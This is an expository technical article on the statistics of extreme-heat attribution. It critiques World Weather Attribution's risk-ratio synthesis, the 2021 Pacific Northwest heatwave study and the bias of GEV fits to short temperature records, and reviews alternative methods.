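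The two rules change the best estimate by about a quarter and the lower limit by only 5%. Otto and colleagues consider both rules arbitrary and exact numbers this large meaningless. They have high confidence that there is a strong trend but low confidence in the number, so they report only the lower bound for this event. They also want any such study to state that the event is too rare to quantify in the counterfactual climate. In World Weather Attribution's *Can we come up with a meaningful number?* (2024), co-founder Friederike Otto says a number given for an infinite change in likelihood is just an illustration.

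Stating only a lower bound does not fully solve the problem, because the value substituted for infinity affects the weights, which affect the lower bound. Pinto and colleagues point out that this happens even when every dataset has a finite lower limit. They reported that climate change had made the October average more than 100 times as likely. That figure is well below both 860 and 906, so the choice of rule did not affect their conclusion. Rounding down this far is a sensible safeguard.

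### Whether to weight by precision

Otto and colleagues defend weighting mainly as a way to avoid missing real effects. Weather records are short, so ratios estimated from them have very wide intervals. If observations always count for half, the merged interval will often include a ratio of 1, and researchers will report no clear influence of climate change. Otto and colleagues argue that missing a real effect could create a dangerous false sense of security, though scientists usually worry more about false alarms. Which mistake does more harm is a matter of judgement, and a reader with different priorities could reasonably prefer the wider interval.

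The main objection is that the merged interval can be too narrow. A model with many simulated years has a small sampling error and therefore a large weight, even if it represents heatwaves badly. If its result falls within the range of less precise models, the spread term stays at zero and the merged interval becomes very narrow. The method also cannot detect errors that all the models share, because these errors do not make the models' results differ. Only the comparison with observations can reveal them, which is why the group also calculates the unweighted result.

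Weighting has another drawback when ratios are very large. It pulls the average towards the smaller ratios, whether or not the models that produce them are better, because the interval tends to widen as the ratio grows. In the Madagascar table, the model EC-Earth3 has a ratio of 440 with an interval from 93 to 4,400, and NorESM1-M_REMO2015 has a ratio of 1.7 million with an interval from 6,700 to 70 billion. Before the spread term is added, EC-Earth3 has about 18 times the weight of NorESM1-M_REMO2015.

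World Weather Attribution's *Methods used Siberian heat analysis 2020* describes the unweighted average as the more conservative of the two. For Madagascar, it is more conservative only in that its interval is wider. ERA5 gave a higher ratio than most models, so increasing ERA5's share from about a tenth to a half raises the lower limit from about 900 to 1,300. An analyst who wants a cautious lower bound should calculate both versions and use the smaller value.

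The group chooses between the two versions after seeing how well the models perform. For three-day rainfall in the Seine basin, observations and models agreed and the models represented the weather well, so Otto and colleagues used the weighted result, an increase in probability of at least 40%. For evaporation in western Ethiopia, both the models and the observation-based datasets disagreed widely, so they preferred the unweighted interval. They did not merge the results at all for winter storms like Friederike, which struck Europe in January 2018. Observed wind speeds over land had fallen strongly, but the models did not reproduce the decline, probably because they left out changes in the roughness of the land surface.

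This flexibility lets researchers use what they know about a model's faults, but it also lets them choose a method after seeing its result. The group publishes both versions, which at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice.

Otto and colleagues justify reporting only the lower bound for heat partly by noting that climate models often underestimate the observed trend in heat extremes. If all the models warm too slowly, the merged ratio is too low, so a lower bound is safe to report. This argument fails where models warm too fast, as the model apparently did in the study of the 2011 heatwave in the central United States. Weighting by precision would not have corrected that error.

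### Merging temperature changes instead of ratios

The synthesis can also combine changes in intensity, which are always finite for temperature. For the average October temperature in Madagascar, the 20 models gave changes between 0.86 and 1.8 °C, compared with 1.42 °C in ERA5. The merged change was 1.37 °C, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.71 °C. The synthesis required no substitute values, and Pinto and colleagues note that the weighted and unweighted results were nearly the same.

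Analysts can also calculate a ratio from the merged change. With ERA5's standard deviation of 0.526 °C and a 100-year event, a shift of 1.37 °C gives a ratio of about 24,000, and the interval for the shift gives a range from 1,100 to 820,000. Combining the smallest shift with the largest standard deviation in ERA5's 95% interval, 0.594 °C, still gives a ratio of about 400. This calculation doesn't require replacing infinite ratios with a finite number, and it supports the claim that climate change made the heat more than 100 times as likely, provided that the normal distribution describes the tail.

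This calculation gives every model the same variability, so it discards the models' differences in spread and shape. It can also make the ratio infinite again when the fitted distribution has an upper bound. For the warmest week of October nights in Antananarivo, the merged change was 1.62 °C, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.14 °C. Pinto and colleagues' GEV fit to ERA5 has a scale of 0.748 °C and a shape of −0.30, which puts a 20-year event 1.02 °C below today's upper bound. Every change in the merged interval is larger than 1.02 °C, so the ratio is infinite across the whole interval.

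That apparent certainty comes from holding the shape parameter fixed. The parameter's 95% interval in ERA5 is −0.54 to −0.005. If the shape is −0.1 and the scale and shift stay the same, the ratio is about 31. Pinto and colleagues reported a ratio of more than 100 for these nights, although the lower limit from ERA5 alone was 12. The higher bound therefore depends on the climate models and on the numbers that replaced their infinite ratios.

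## The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, a month before the usual peak of summer, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest broke local records by several degrees. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record, and the heat killed an estimated 619 people in the province alone. In early July, Philip, Kew and colleagues published a first analysis for World Weather Attribution, *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heatwave on the Pacific Coast*, and later revised it for a journal. Both versions give a risk ratio of at least 150. They based that number on a disputed fit to 72 years of data and on 21 sets of climate model runs, nine of which gave an infinite ratio.

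The study region includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver but leaves out the rainforest to the west and the dry country to the east. Philip and colleagues averaged the daily maximum temperature over the region for each day since 1950 and took the highest value of each year. In the ERA5 reanalysis, the 2021 value was 39.7 °C, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C.

### Three fits to one record

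Philip and colleagues fitted a shifting GEV distribution in three ways, which differ only in how they treat 2021.

| Treatment of 2021 | Shape | Return period today | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | about −0.4 | none: the upper bound is 35.5 °C (± 1.3 °C) | undefined (zero divided by zero) |
| Value left out, but the event must be possible | about −0.2 | at least 10,000 years | none given |
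| Included | −0.5 to 0 | about 1,000 years (at least 100) | 390 (3.2 to infinity) |

The fit without 2021 describes the earlier years very well, but the heatwave was 4.2 °C above the fit's upper bound. Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, a co-leader of World Weather Attribution, said, "Our standard methods of evaluation didn't work" (Harvey, 2021, *Heat wave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change*).

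Following the group's protocol, the researchers constrained the fit by discarding every bootstrap refit that made the 2021 temperature impossible. A referee objected that this looked like a subjective choice made to obtain a specific result. In their *Response to Reviewer #1*, the researchers defend it as a compromise that uses the fact that the event happened but not its exact temperature. But the remaining refits match the earlier years noticeably worse, and they still imply that the heatwave was extraordinarily rare.

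For their main result, Philip and colleagues included 2021 like any other year. They normally avoid this when they have chosen a region for its extreme heat. Here, they argued, they had chosen the general area because of the heat but set its exact boundaries by population and terrain. Including 2021 also uses all the available data.

They conceded that none of the three fits is fully satisfying and that a robust fit is not possible with so few years. The referee argued that nobody can correctly estimate a 1,000-year event from 72 yearly maxima, and noted that the 2021 value lies outside the confidence intervals even of the fit that includes it. The *Response to Reviewer #1* mentions that maxima over two and five years gave similar results, but this check has limited value because it uses the same 72 years.

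The 1,000-year estimate may be too high or too low. In the July 2021 report, Philip and colleagues suspected that it was too high, because they had chosen the region partly for its heat. Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, identify a bias in the opposite direction. An ordinary fit that includes the event that prompted the study tends to underestimate its return period. Correcting for the fact that the data series ends with that event raises the return period at Portland's airport from 736 years (95% interval 147 to 5,744) to 1,830 years (183 to 16,987). Each interval contains both estimates, so the record is compatible with either.

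### How the choice of fit affects the ratio

The ratio depends heavily on the return period. In the earlier example (scale 1.7 °C, shape −0.2, shift 2 °C), it is 86 for a 100-year event, 980,000 for a 1,000-year event and infinite for a 10,000-year event. Choosing the fit with 2021 over the constrained fit therefore gave a more cautious ratio. But a return period of 100 years is also within the uncertainty, and in this example it would put the ratio below 150. Philip and colleagues write that their general result is not strongly tied to the exact return period. This is true of the conclusion that warming made such heat far more likely, but less true of the size of the ratio.

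The observed ratio of 390 also depends on the shape. For the observations, the July 2021 report lists a scale of 1.7 °C, a shape of −0.2 and a shift of 3.1 °C. These values would make the ratio for a 1,000-year event infinite, and a shift of 2.1 °C would be enough to do this. With the same scale and shift, a ratio of 390 requires a shape of about −0.12. The published figures therefore cannot all describe the same fitted curve, although both shapes are well inside the 95% interval.

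### Portland, Seattle and New Westminster

Philip and colleagues also analysed three weather stations, again including 2021 in the fits. New Westminster represents the Vancouver area.

| | Portland | Seattle–Tacoma | New Westminster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of data | 1938 | 1948 | 1875 |
| Previous record | 41.7 °C | 39.4 °C | 37.6 °C |
| Maximum in 2021 | 46.7 °C | 42.2 °C | 41.4 °C |
| Return period today | 700 years (at least 70) | 300 years (at least 40) | 1,000 years (at least 70) |
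| Risk ratio | infinite (at least 6) | infinite (at least 7) | infinite (at least 170) |
| Increase in temperature | 3.4 °C (0.3 to 5.3) | 3.8 °C (0.7 to 5.7) | 3.4 °C (1.9 to 5.5) |

The best estimate of the risk ratio is infinite at all three stations, but the lower bounds on the ratio at Portland and Seattle are modest. The data there are compatible with a shift of well under 1 °C, which would not push the event past the distribution's upper bound. The longer record at New Westminster rules out such small shifts, so the lower bound on the ratio is much higher there.

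That record has its own weakness because it combines three sites. Until 1966, the station stood 118 metres above sea level near the city centre. It then moved to a much lower site, and the data since 1980 come from Pitt Meadows, farther from the sea's cooling influence. These moves would tend to raise the measured maxima even if the climate had not changed. Climatologists have adjusted the record for the moves, but any error in the adjustment affects the trend and therefore the bound of 170. Philip and colleagues say the composite record may add uncertainty but do not expect it to change the results substantially.

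The three stations all recorded the same heatwave, so they do not provide three independent confirmations of how rare it was.

### From 21 models to "at least 150"

Philip and colleagues then compared each climate model with observations on the seasonal cycle, the geographical pattern of hot extremes, and the scale and shape of the fitted GEV distribution. Twenty-one models with a total of 224 runs passed. (The count includes two ensembles of one French model, IPSL-CM6A-LR.)

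The models differ widely in how hot the region can get. A 1,000-year event is 30 °C in NESM3 and 43 °C in CAM5.1. Under the fitted parameters, the observed 39.7 °C would be impossible in NESM3 and would occur about every 10 to 20 years in CAM5.1. The researchers therefore evaluated each model at its own 1,000-year event. The table shows some of the results from the July 2021 report.

| Model (number of runs) | 1,000-year event | Increase in temperature | Risk ratio |
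|---|---|---|---|
| CNRM-CM6-1 (1) | 34 °C | 0.22 °C (−0.51 to 0.95) | 1.9 (0 to infinity) |
| CAM5.1 (99) | 43 °C | 1.6 °C (1.5 to 1.8) | 240 (150 to 380) |
| CanESM5 (50) | 38 °C | 2.0 °C (1.9 to 2.1) | 1,600 (260 to 67,000) |
| IPSL-CM6A-LR (6) | 34 °C | 1.7 °C (1.4 to 2.0) | 150,000 (50 to infinity) |
| IPSL-CM6A-LR (32) | 34 °C | 2.6 °C (2.4 to 2.9) | infinite (infinity to infinity) |
| MPI-ESM1-2-LR (10) | 32 °C | 1.6 °C (1.4 to 1.9) | infinite (110 billion to infinity) |

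CAM5.1 and MPI-ESM1-2-LR show how little the risk ratio may depend on the amount of warming. Extremes warm by 1.6 °C in both models and the scale parameters are almost equal, but the shape parameters are −0.18 and −0.26, respectively. That difference alone can turn a risk ratio in the hundreds into an infinite one.

Nine of the 21 best estimates are infinite, and only three models have a finite upper limit. For the synthesis, Philip and colleagues replaced infinite values with 10,000, as in the Madagascar study. They call the result conservative because the replacement lowers the average. The lower limit for MPI-ESM1-2-LR alone is far above 10,000.

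They reported only the lower end of the merged interval, a ratio of at least 150. Only five of the models have a lower limit that high on their own, and 15 have one below 100. Combining independent runs can legitimately give a narrower interval than most single models give, but the bound of 150 also depends on the weights and the substituted values. The lower limit from the observations alone is 3.2.

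The referee considered the uncertainties too large for the results to be useful. The *Response to Reviewer #1* replies that the model result holds regardless of the heatwave's true return period, because it describes 1,000-year events in the region. On this reading, heat that now occurs once in 1,000 years occurred less than once in 150,000 years in the late-nineteenth-century climate. The defence is sound, but it means the figure applies to the June 2021 heatwave only if that was roughly a 1,000-year event.

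### Two degrees hotter

Philip and colleagues estimated the change in intensity without substituting any values. After merging observations and models, they concluded that human influence had made the heatwave about 2.0 °C hotter (interval 1.2 to 2.8 °C). Observations alone gave an estimate of 3.1 °C (1.2 to 4.8 °C).

Subtracting 2.0 °C from the regional maximum leaves 37.7 °C, still 3.7 °C above the old record. A shift in the distribution therefore accounts for only part of the jump in 2021.

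For a world 2 °C warmer than in 1850–1900, the models gave a further increase of 1.3 °C (0.8 to 1.7) and a best estimate of 175 for the probability ratio relative to today. Philip and colleagues concluded that today's 1,000-year event would then occur every 5 to 10 years, though with large uncertainties.

This conclusion is doubtful. An event with a yearly probability of 0.001 can become at most 1,000 times as likely, because no probability exceeds 1. The July 2021 report lists future ratios above 1,000 for seven models, including four that are infinite. Such ratios are possible only if the event is rarer than once in 1,000 years today, for example because the calculation used the 1,000-year event of the warmer climate. With a scale parameter of 1.7 °C and a shape parameter of −0.2, a shift of 1.3 °C would make today's 1,000-year event occur about once every 90 years.

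### Bad luck or a different process

Philip and colleagues left open two explanations for the size of the jump. The heatwave may have come from the same population as earlier ones, with a very improbable event falling within a short record by bad luck. Or physical processes may have amplified the heat in a way not represented in the earlier record. The researchers assumed the first explanation throughout their calculations and wrote that they would not expect their method to work under the second.

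The researchers had first described the alternative as "new nonlinearities". The referee objected that warming might also change how often well-known processes occur, which would alter the distribution without any new process. In their *Reply to the reviewer*, the researchers accepted the point and changed the wording. They attributed the problem with the fit to the short record and how extreme the event was, possibly together with mechanisms not previously seen in the region.

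Some of the evidence suggests that the heatwave was bad luck. About 1% of earlier June and July days had a circulation pattern similar to that of 28 June 2021. That share is typical for this kind of weather, so Philip and colleagues judged that the circulation was probably not exceptional. The climate models also did not show the sudden increase in extreme heat that the alternative would require. *The 2021 western North America heat wave among the most extreme events* (Thompson, Kennedy-Asser and colleagues, 2022) found that, at current greenhouse gas levels, the CanESM5 model produces heat as extreme, relative to its own climate, as that of 2021.

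The case for amplification comes mainly from Bartusek, Kornhuber and Ting (2022), in *2021 North American heatwave amplified by climate change-driven nonlinear interactions*. In a larger region, they found that temperatures peaked about 10 °C above normal. The usual linear warming effects of high pressure and dry soil accounted for about 7 °C, and they attribute the other 3 °C to interactions between the causes. One likely interaction is a feedback in which dry soil cools less by evaporation, so the air above it heats up and dries the soil further. *Drivers and Mechanisms of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* also estimates that unusual soil moisture contributed 3 °C over a large area.

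It is much harder to estimate how this changed the probability. Bartusek and colleagues compared climate simulations in which soil moisture responded to the weather with simulations in which it did not. They estimated that the response made a June as unusually hot as June 2021 about 400 times as likely, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.03 to 4 million.

A soil feedback also does not prove that the heatwave came from a separate population. Bartusek and colleagues note that earlier hot extremes in the region tended to exceed the linear predictions too. If the same feedback operated more weakly in those years, the record contains some information about it, and the two explanations differ only in degree.

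If the heatwave was due to chance, the published bound on the risk ratio still holds. If warming has strengthened the process behind it, the ratio could be higher. For example, raising p1 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 while keeping p0 at 1 in 150,000 would raise the ratio from 150 to 750. But if a process unrelated to warming can also produce such heat once in 10,000 years in either climate, the ratio would fall from 150 to about 10.

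Bartusek and colleagues fitted a GEV distribution, letting the scale as well as the location vary with global temperature. They estimated a return period of about 200 years in 2021, with an interval from 25 years to infinity. Under the same fit, the event was impossible in the average climate of 1986–2021, so the probability ratio between 2021 and that period is infinite, with a lower bound of 13. They defined the event over a larger area than Philip and colleagues did and used daily mean temperatures, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

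*Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* concludes that confidence in attribution statements based on fits to past data is low for this event, because the temperatures were so far above the fitted bounds. Michael Wehner, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the rapid analysis.

### How often to expect such an event somewhere on land

A 1,000-year event in one region is less surprising when many regions could have had one. Philip and colleagues estimated that the heat affected an area of about 1,500 by 1,500 kilometres, or 1.5% of the world's land, which leaves room for roughly 60 such areas. If heatwaves in these areas are independent, a 1,000-year heatwave should occur somewhere about every 15 years, and a 100-year heatwave about every 1.5 years. They concluded that bad luck was a plausible explanation at first sight but that the estimate needed further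 research.

The arithmetic is a good enough approximation. Miralles and Davison give the exact formula for *S* independent regions and a local return period of *m* years:

return period anywhere = 1 / [1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*S*]

With *m* = 1,000 and *S* = 60, the result is 17 years. The assumptions behind these inputs are more questionable.

One assumption is that the regions are independent. Large atmospheric waves can bring heat to several continents at once, and Bartusek and colleagues found unusual warmth in central Eurasia and northeastern Siberia during the same days. Miralles and Davison show that such dependence reduces the effective number of regions. If it were 30 instead of 60, the return period would double to 34 years. However, researchers can draw a boundary around the heat after it has happened instead of using a fixed grid of 60 areas, which gives more than 60 opportunities for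 an extreme result.

The calculation also assumes that the return period for the study region applies to the much larger area affected by the heat.

The most serious weakness of the calculation is that its 1,000-year return period comes from the fit that includes 2021. That fit already assumes that the heatwave belonged to the same population as earlier ones, so the calculation cannot independently support that assumption. With the return period of 10,000 years or more from the constrained fit, such a heatwave would occur somewhere on land at most once in about 170 years. The chance of seeing at least one in a 72-year record would then be no more than about 35%, which would make luck a less convincing explanation, though still a possible one.

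Observations from the rest of the world offer a rough check. Thompson and colleagues divided the land into regions of about half a million square kilometres and measured how far the hottest days departed from the climate of the previous decade. They found eight events since 1968, including the 2021 heatwave in Alberta, that exceeded four standard deviations in at least one of two reanalyses. That is about one every seven years, broadly in line with the 15-year estimate. But their regions are much smaller than the area affected in 2021, and four standard deviations do not correspond to any particular return period.

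Thompson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) later found, in *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves*, that the temperature record is statistically exceptional in 31% of the regions they examined. According to climate models, such records can occur anywhere. This makes the Pacific Northwest look less like a special case, but so many exceptional records could also mean that extreme value fits to short data series often put the upper bound too low.

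## Why short records misjudge the upper bound

Fits to a few dozen yearly maxima tend to put the upper bound too low, so they assign zero probability to temperatures that can occur. The Pacific Northwest fit that left out 2021 put the bound 4.2 °C below the temperature reached that year. The error affects p0 more than p1, so it also distorts their ratio.

### How the fitted bound ends up too low

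The region in the earlier example had a location parameter of 30 °C, a scale of 1.7 °C and a shape of −0.2, which put its true bound at 38.5 °C. The hottest of 70 summers there will typically reach about 35.1 °C. There are no data in the 3.4 °C between that temperature and the bound, so the fit has to extrapolate from how the tail thins out at lower temperatures.

That extrapolation depends mainly on the shape parameter, which is hard to estimate. For yearly maxima of snow accumulation, *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) gives a typical standard error of about 0.14. In the example, an error of only 0.05 would move the bound down to 36.8 °C or up to 41.3 °C.

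The hottest summer on record also sets a minimum for the upper bound, since every observation has to lie below it, but no observation sets a maximum. *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems* (2025) warns that the uncertainty is therefore lopsided and that the fit is sensitive to observations near the bound. A short record rarely includes such observations, and without them the bound appears too low.

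Krakauer measured the effect with 100 artificial datasets of 100 values each. The true bound was 5, but the median fitted bound was 4.70. The lowest fitted bound was 2.83, a level that values from the true distribution exceed about once in 65 years.

He also tested the fits on real temperatures from ERA5. For each of his 100 places, he fitted a shifting GEV distribution to at least 30 years of data, forecast the next year's maximum, and repeated this for every later year. In 33 of 5,400 forecasts (0.6%), the next year's maximum exceeded the fitted bound, which should never happen if the bound is correct.

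### What the error does to p1, p0 and their ratio

If the bound is too low, p1 is too small and the estimated return period of a record event is too long. p0 is too small by a larger factor, because it comes from a point farther out on the same curve.

The table shows this for an event with a true return period of 1,000 years, a true shape of −0.1, a scale of 1.7 °C and a shift of 2 °C. Each row assumes the fit is correct except for the shape. In the third column, the analyst uses the observed temperature as the threshold. In the last column, the analyst sets p1 to 1 in 1,000 and uses the temperature with that probability in the fit as the threshold.

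| Fitted shape | Estimated return period today | Risk ratio, temperature fixed | Risk ratio, p1 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 310 years | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| −0.10 (true) | 1,000 years | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| −0.15 | 9,800 years | 3,100 | 98 |
| −0.20 | 12 trillion years | infinite | 980,000 |
| −0.25 | never occurs | undefined | infinite |

The errors in p1 and p0 have the same direction but do not cancel. With the temperature fixed, a shape parameter that is 0.05 too high divides the ratio by about 3, and one that is 0.05 too low multiplies it by more than 200. Fixing p1 helps but leaves the whole error in p0. A real fit would also adjust the location and scale, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its likely size.

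The bootstrap does not correct this bias. No resample can contain a summer hotter than the record, and about 37% of resamples leave out the record year. The refitted bounds therefore also tend to be too low, which can make the lower limit of the risk ratio too high.

Errors cancel better in estimates of the change in intensity, which depends on the shift in the distribution and much less on its shape. Huang, Stein and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial-scale climate simulations*, used two 1,000-year runs of the climate model CCSM3, one with pre-industrial carbon dioxide and one in a climate 3.4 °C warmer. They fitted GEV distributions to the full runs for the contiguous United States and found that hot extremes mostly warmed in step with average summer temperatures. They then cut both runs into segments of 20 or 50 years, refitted the distributions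 to each pair of segments, and compared the estimated changes with those from the full runs.

The estimated changes in the 20-, 50- and 100-year events had little overall bias, but they were widely scattered. In 20-year segments, the error was often as large as the change itself. Huang and colleagues conclude that estimates can be very poor when a record is no longer than the return period of interest. In most attribution studies of record heat, the record is much shorter than the return period, with about 70 years of data for an event that may occur once in 1,000 years.

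### How long a record has to be

Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, looked for the minimum record length using a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. Its climate is statistically the same at every longitude and in both hemispheres, so they could combine 248 simulated years from each of 52 locations into a series of 12,896 years. They fitted one GEV distribution to the whole series as a reference and others to short pieces of it.

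Where the true shape was negative, estimates from short pieces were even more negative. This bias generally disappeared once the pieces were 30 to 50 years long, depending on the variable and the latitude. Temperature needed longer records than rainfall, and 30-year pieces often still gave shape estimates that were substantially too low.

The test was repeated with a 500-year simulation from a realistic climate model, GFDL-ESM4, in which the shape parameter for temperature was negative in every region. Estimates of the 100-year temperature from short pieces of the simulation were as much as 1.5 °C too low. The bias was much smaller with 50-year pieces, but there were only ten of these at each location.

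"Unbiased" here means the median of many estimates is about right. Patel and Schneider stress that a single 50-year record still often gives the wrong answer, and observations provide only a single record. Climate models can provide many runs, but taking the median of separate fits to each short run preserves the bias, however many runs there are. A single fit to all the runs together avoids this bias, provided they represent the same climate.

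The minimum of 30 to 50 years comes from climates that were not warming, so it is probably too low for attribution studies. Zeder and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature Extremes*, tested the shifting fit itself on climate model ensembles and on artificial data drawn from GEV distributions. Slides by Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, describe the test on the ensembles:

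1. Fit a shifting GEV distribution to all the runs of an ensemble together (84 runs of the model CESM1.2 or 90 of CESM2), and calculate the 100-year temperature as a reference.
2. Fit the same kind of distribution to 71 years from a single run, about the length of the record available before the 2021 heatwave.
3. Compare the short fit's 100-year temperature with the reference, and calculate the return period that the short fit gives for the reference temperature.

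The fits to short records generally underestimate the 100-year temperature and overestimate the return period. The bias vanishes in larger samples, but Zeder and colleagues found that it has grown in recent decades as the warming signal has emerged. A 71-year record is therefore too short, even though it exceeds Patel and Schneider's minimum.

An earlier analysis by Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2022), *The challenges of assessing low-likelihood temperature extremes with empirical data*, used about 37,000 simulated years to check whether temperatures exceeded the fitted upper bound. Temperatures exceeded it in a large fraction of cases, mostly during the period of warming. In those cases, the fits made before the bound was exceeded had consistently underestimated the shape parameter.

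*Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?* (2023), by the same group, reports simulated heatwaves comparable to that of 2021 that fits to the preceding years would have given zero probability. Because this failure can occur in a model whose physical equations never change, the failure of the fit in 2021 is weak evidence that a new physical process caused the heatwave. The result does not show how rare the real heatwave was.

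Using one maximum per year may also cause error. *How long should a block be?* (2026) notes that the best shape for finite blocks can differ from the theoretical limit for very large ones. Zeder and Fischer (2020), in *The challenge of estimating high return levels with short records*, found that blocks that are too small can cause substantial bias. For heat, block size seems to matter less than the length of the record. When Huang and colleagues tried blocks longer than a year, the shape did not change systematically for hot extremes, although it did for cold extremes at high latitudes.

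### Including or excluding the event that prompted the study

Whether the event is included affects the estimate of the tail as well as the trend. Excluding it discards the observation with the most information about the tail, but including it makes the tail look too heavy, because the event determined when the record ends.

Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, analysed this problem for flood defences. They assumed that an analysis happens as soon as a value exceeds a threshold. For exponentially distributed data, they proved that return level estimates are too high on average if the analysis includes that value and too low if it excludes it. By their formulas, the errors are +17% and −5% for a threshold with a return period of 100 observations, and +4% and −0.7% for one of 1,000.

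The errors shrink for rarer events because a rarer event takes longer to occur on average, which makes the record longer. But real studies often have a short record and a very rare event. In simulations where Miralles and Davison kept the record at 200 years, the bias from including the event was larger for rarer events.

In December 2015, the flow of the River Lune in northern England reached 1,740 cubic metres per second, the highest ever measured in the United Kingdom. Without that value, the 48-year record gave the flood an estimated return period of about 2,600 years. Including it reduced the estimate to about 190 years and raised the shape parameter from −0.07 to 0.04, so the fitted distribution no longer had an upper bound.

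Barlow and colleagues propose a correction that includes the event but allows for the reason the study took place. If η is the threshold that would have prompted a study, the analyst

- divides the probability density of each earlier value by F(η), the probability of staying below the threshold
- divides the density of the final value by 1 − F(η), the probability of exceeding it
- finds the parameters that maximise the product of all these terms.

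The final value then affects the fit only through how far it exceeded the threshold. For the Lune, the corrected shape parameter was −0.04. In simulations with a fixed threshold, 95% intervals from this method had close to the right coverage, whereas excluding the event often made their upper limits too low.

Nobody writes down the threshold η in advance. For the Lune, it could lie anywhere between the previous record and the 2015 flood, and the width of the confidence interval varied by a factor of 14 across that range. Miralles and Davison recommend trying several plausible values.

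This correction gives the longer return period mentioned earlier for Portland's 2021 temperature of 46.7 °C. The table also gives risk ratios comparing the 2021 and 1951 climates for exceeding the previous record of 41.7 °C.

| Fit | Risk ratio for 41.7 °C (95% interval) | Return period of 46.7 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2021 included | 3.31 (3.20 to 3.44) | 736 years |
| Standard, 2021 excluded | 1.41 (0.94 to 2.10) | infinite |
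| Corrected, 2021 included | 3.77 (3.68 to 3.86) | 1,830 years |
| Corrected, 2021 excluded | 1.51 (1.06 to 2.14) | infinite |

Miralles and Davison consider the ratio more stable than the return period, probably because p1 and p0 tend to rise and fall together. Their claim holds at 41.7 °C, which is within the range of the earlier data. At 46.7 °C, both fits without 2021 put p1 and p0 at zero, so the ratio is undefined. The intervals in the first and third rows also look far too narrow for 84 years of data. They come from the delta method, and Zeder and colleagues warn that such symmetric intervals are misleading for GEV parameters and return levels.

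Including the event more than doubles the ratio in the table, probably because it steepens the estimated trend. But it also makes the tail heavier, which lowers the ratio for very rare events, so neither including nor excluding the event can be assumed to be the cautious choice.

To estimate the event's return period, Miralles and Davison prefer the corrected fit that excludes the event. If that fit makes the event impossible, as in Portland, they prefer the corrected fit that includes it. But in their simulations, the estimate for an event with a true return period of 1,000 years could easily fall between 250 and 4,000 years. They advise against giving a return period for the event unless it is essential.

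### Other ways to fit the same data

Several alternatives to maximum likelihood are meant to give more stable estimates of the shape. Two closely related ones, L-moments and probability-weighted moments, match the distribution to weighted averages of the sorted data. Huang and colleagues found that probability-weighted moments gave much the same results as maximum likelihood but avoided a few absurd ones. For cold extremes at a location in Texas, maximum likelihood gave shapes of 0.10 and 0.60 for one pair of 20-year segments, while probability-weighted moments gave 0.12 and 0.11. The true values were −0.10 and −0.05, so even the more stable estimates had the wrong sign.

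Penalised and Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution for the shape. For example, *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) adapts a penalised method that Martins and Stedinger proposed in 2000, with a prior that favours shapes between −0.5 and 0 for temperature. In tests by Zeder and colleagues, a Bayesian fit partly reduced the bias and made temperatures less likely to exceed the estimated bound.

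The snow study found that an informative prior also greatly narrows the uncertainty in the shape. A narrower interval is an improvement only if the prior is right, and near the bound the prior may largely determine the risk ratio. A prior that favours negative shapes can rule out implausibly low bounds, but it still allows an infinite ratio. Patel and Schneider suggest calculating results for a range of shapes instead of just one. If 30 years of temperatures give a shape of −0.6, for instance, they would use values from −0.6 to −0.3.

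Krakauer's solution is a blended distribution that follows the GEV distribution up to a chosen percentile and then switches smoothly to a Gumbel tail, which has no upper bound. He compared the distributions with a score that penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what happened. Over the 5,400 forecasts, the blended distribution scored between 8,730 and 8,786, depending on where it switched, and a Gumbel distribution scored 9,132 (lower is better). The ordinary GEV distribution's score was infinite because it gave zero probability to the 33 temperatures above its bound.

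For the 1,000-year event with a shape of −0.2 in the earlier example, using the blended tail lowers the risk ratio from 980,000 to between 5 and 6 if the switch takes place at the best-scoring percentiles, roughly the 82nd to the 90th. Most of the forecasts concerned ordinary summers, so the better score is not evidence that the blended tail is accurate at 1,000 years. If temperature has an upper bound, the blended ratio is probably too low.

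More years of data reduce both the bias and the scatter. In Patel and Schneider's simulations, the middle half of the estimates for 1,000-year daily rainfall at one latitude spanned 28.6 mm with 10-year pieces, 12.8 mm with 30-year pieces and 6.8 mm with 100-year pieces. Analysts cannot lengthen a weather record, but they can use data from nearby stations. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) describes a spatial model of the Pacific Northwest in which only 10.3% of stations had a 2021 maximum above the median estimate of their upper bound.

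## Other ways to estimate the tail

Seventy yearly maxima from one place are too few to determine the shape of the tail, so researchers have also used data from neighbouring weather stations and ordinary summer days, atmospheric physics, and weather and climate models. For the 2021 heatwave, some of their estimates put the yearly probability of the observed temperatures above 5% at many stations, while one puts it near one in 100,000 at the worst-hit stations.

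### Pooling weather stations

A heatwave that misses one town may hit the next, so neighbouring records contain information about how hot the first town could get. Statisticians call this trading space for time. *Explaining the unexplainable* applies the idea to 438 stations in the US part of the Pacific Northwest, using only the summers from 1950 to 2020. Its model has three parts:

1. Each station has its own GEV distribution. The location depends on greenhouse gases, drought, El Niño and whether the surroundings are urban. The scale depends on greenhouse gases and El Niño, and the shape is constant over time.
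2. The parameters vary smoothly across the map, with allowance for features such as elevation and distance from the coast. Nearby stations therefore share evidence about the shape of the tail.
3. A component called a copula describes how strongly stations tend to be hot in the same summer. Without it, ten stations hit by one heatwave would count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

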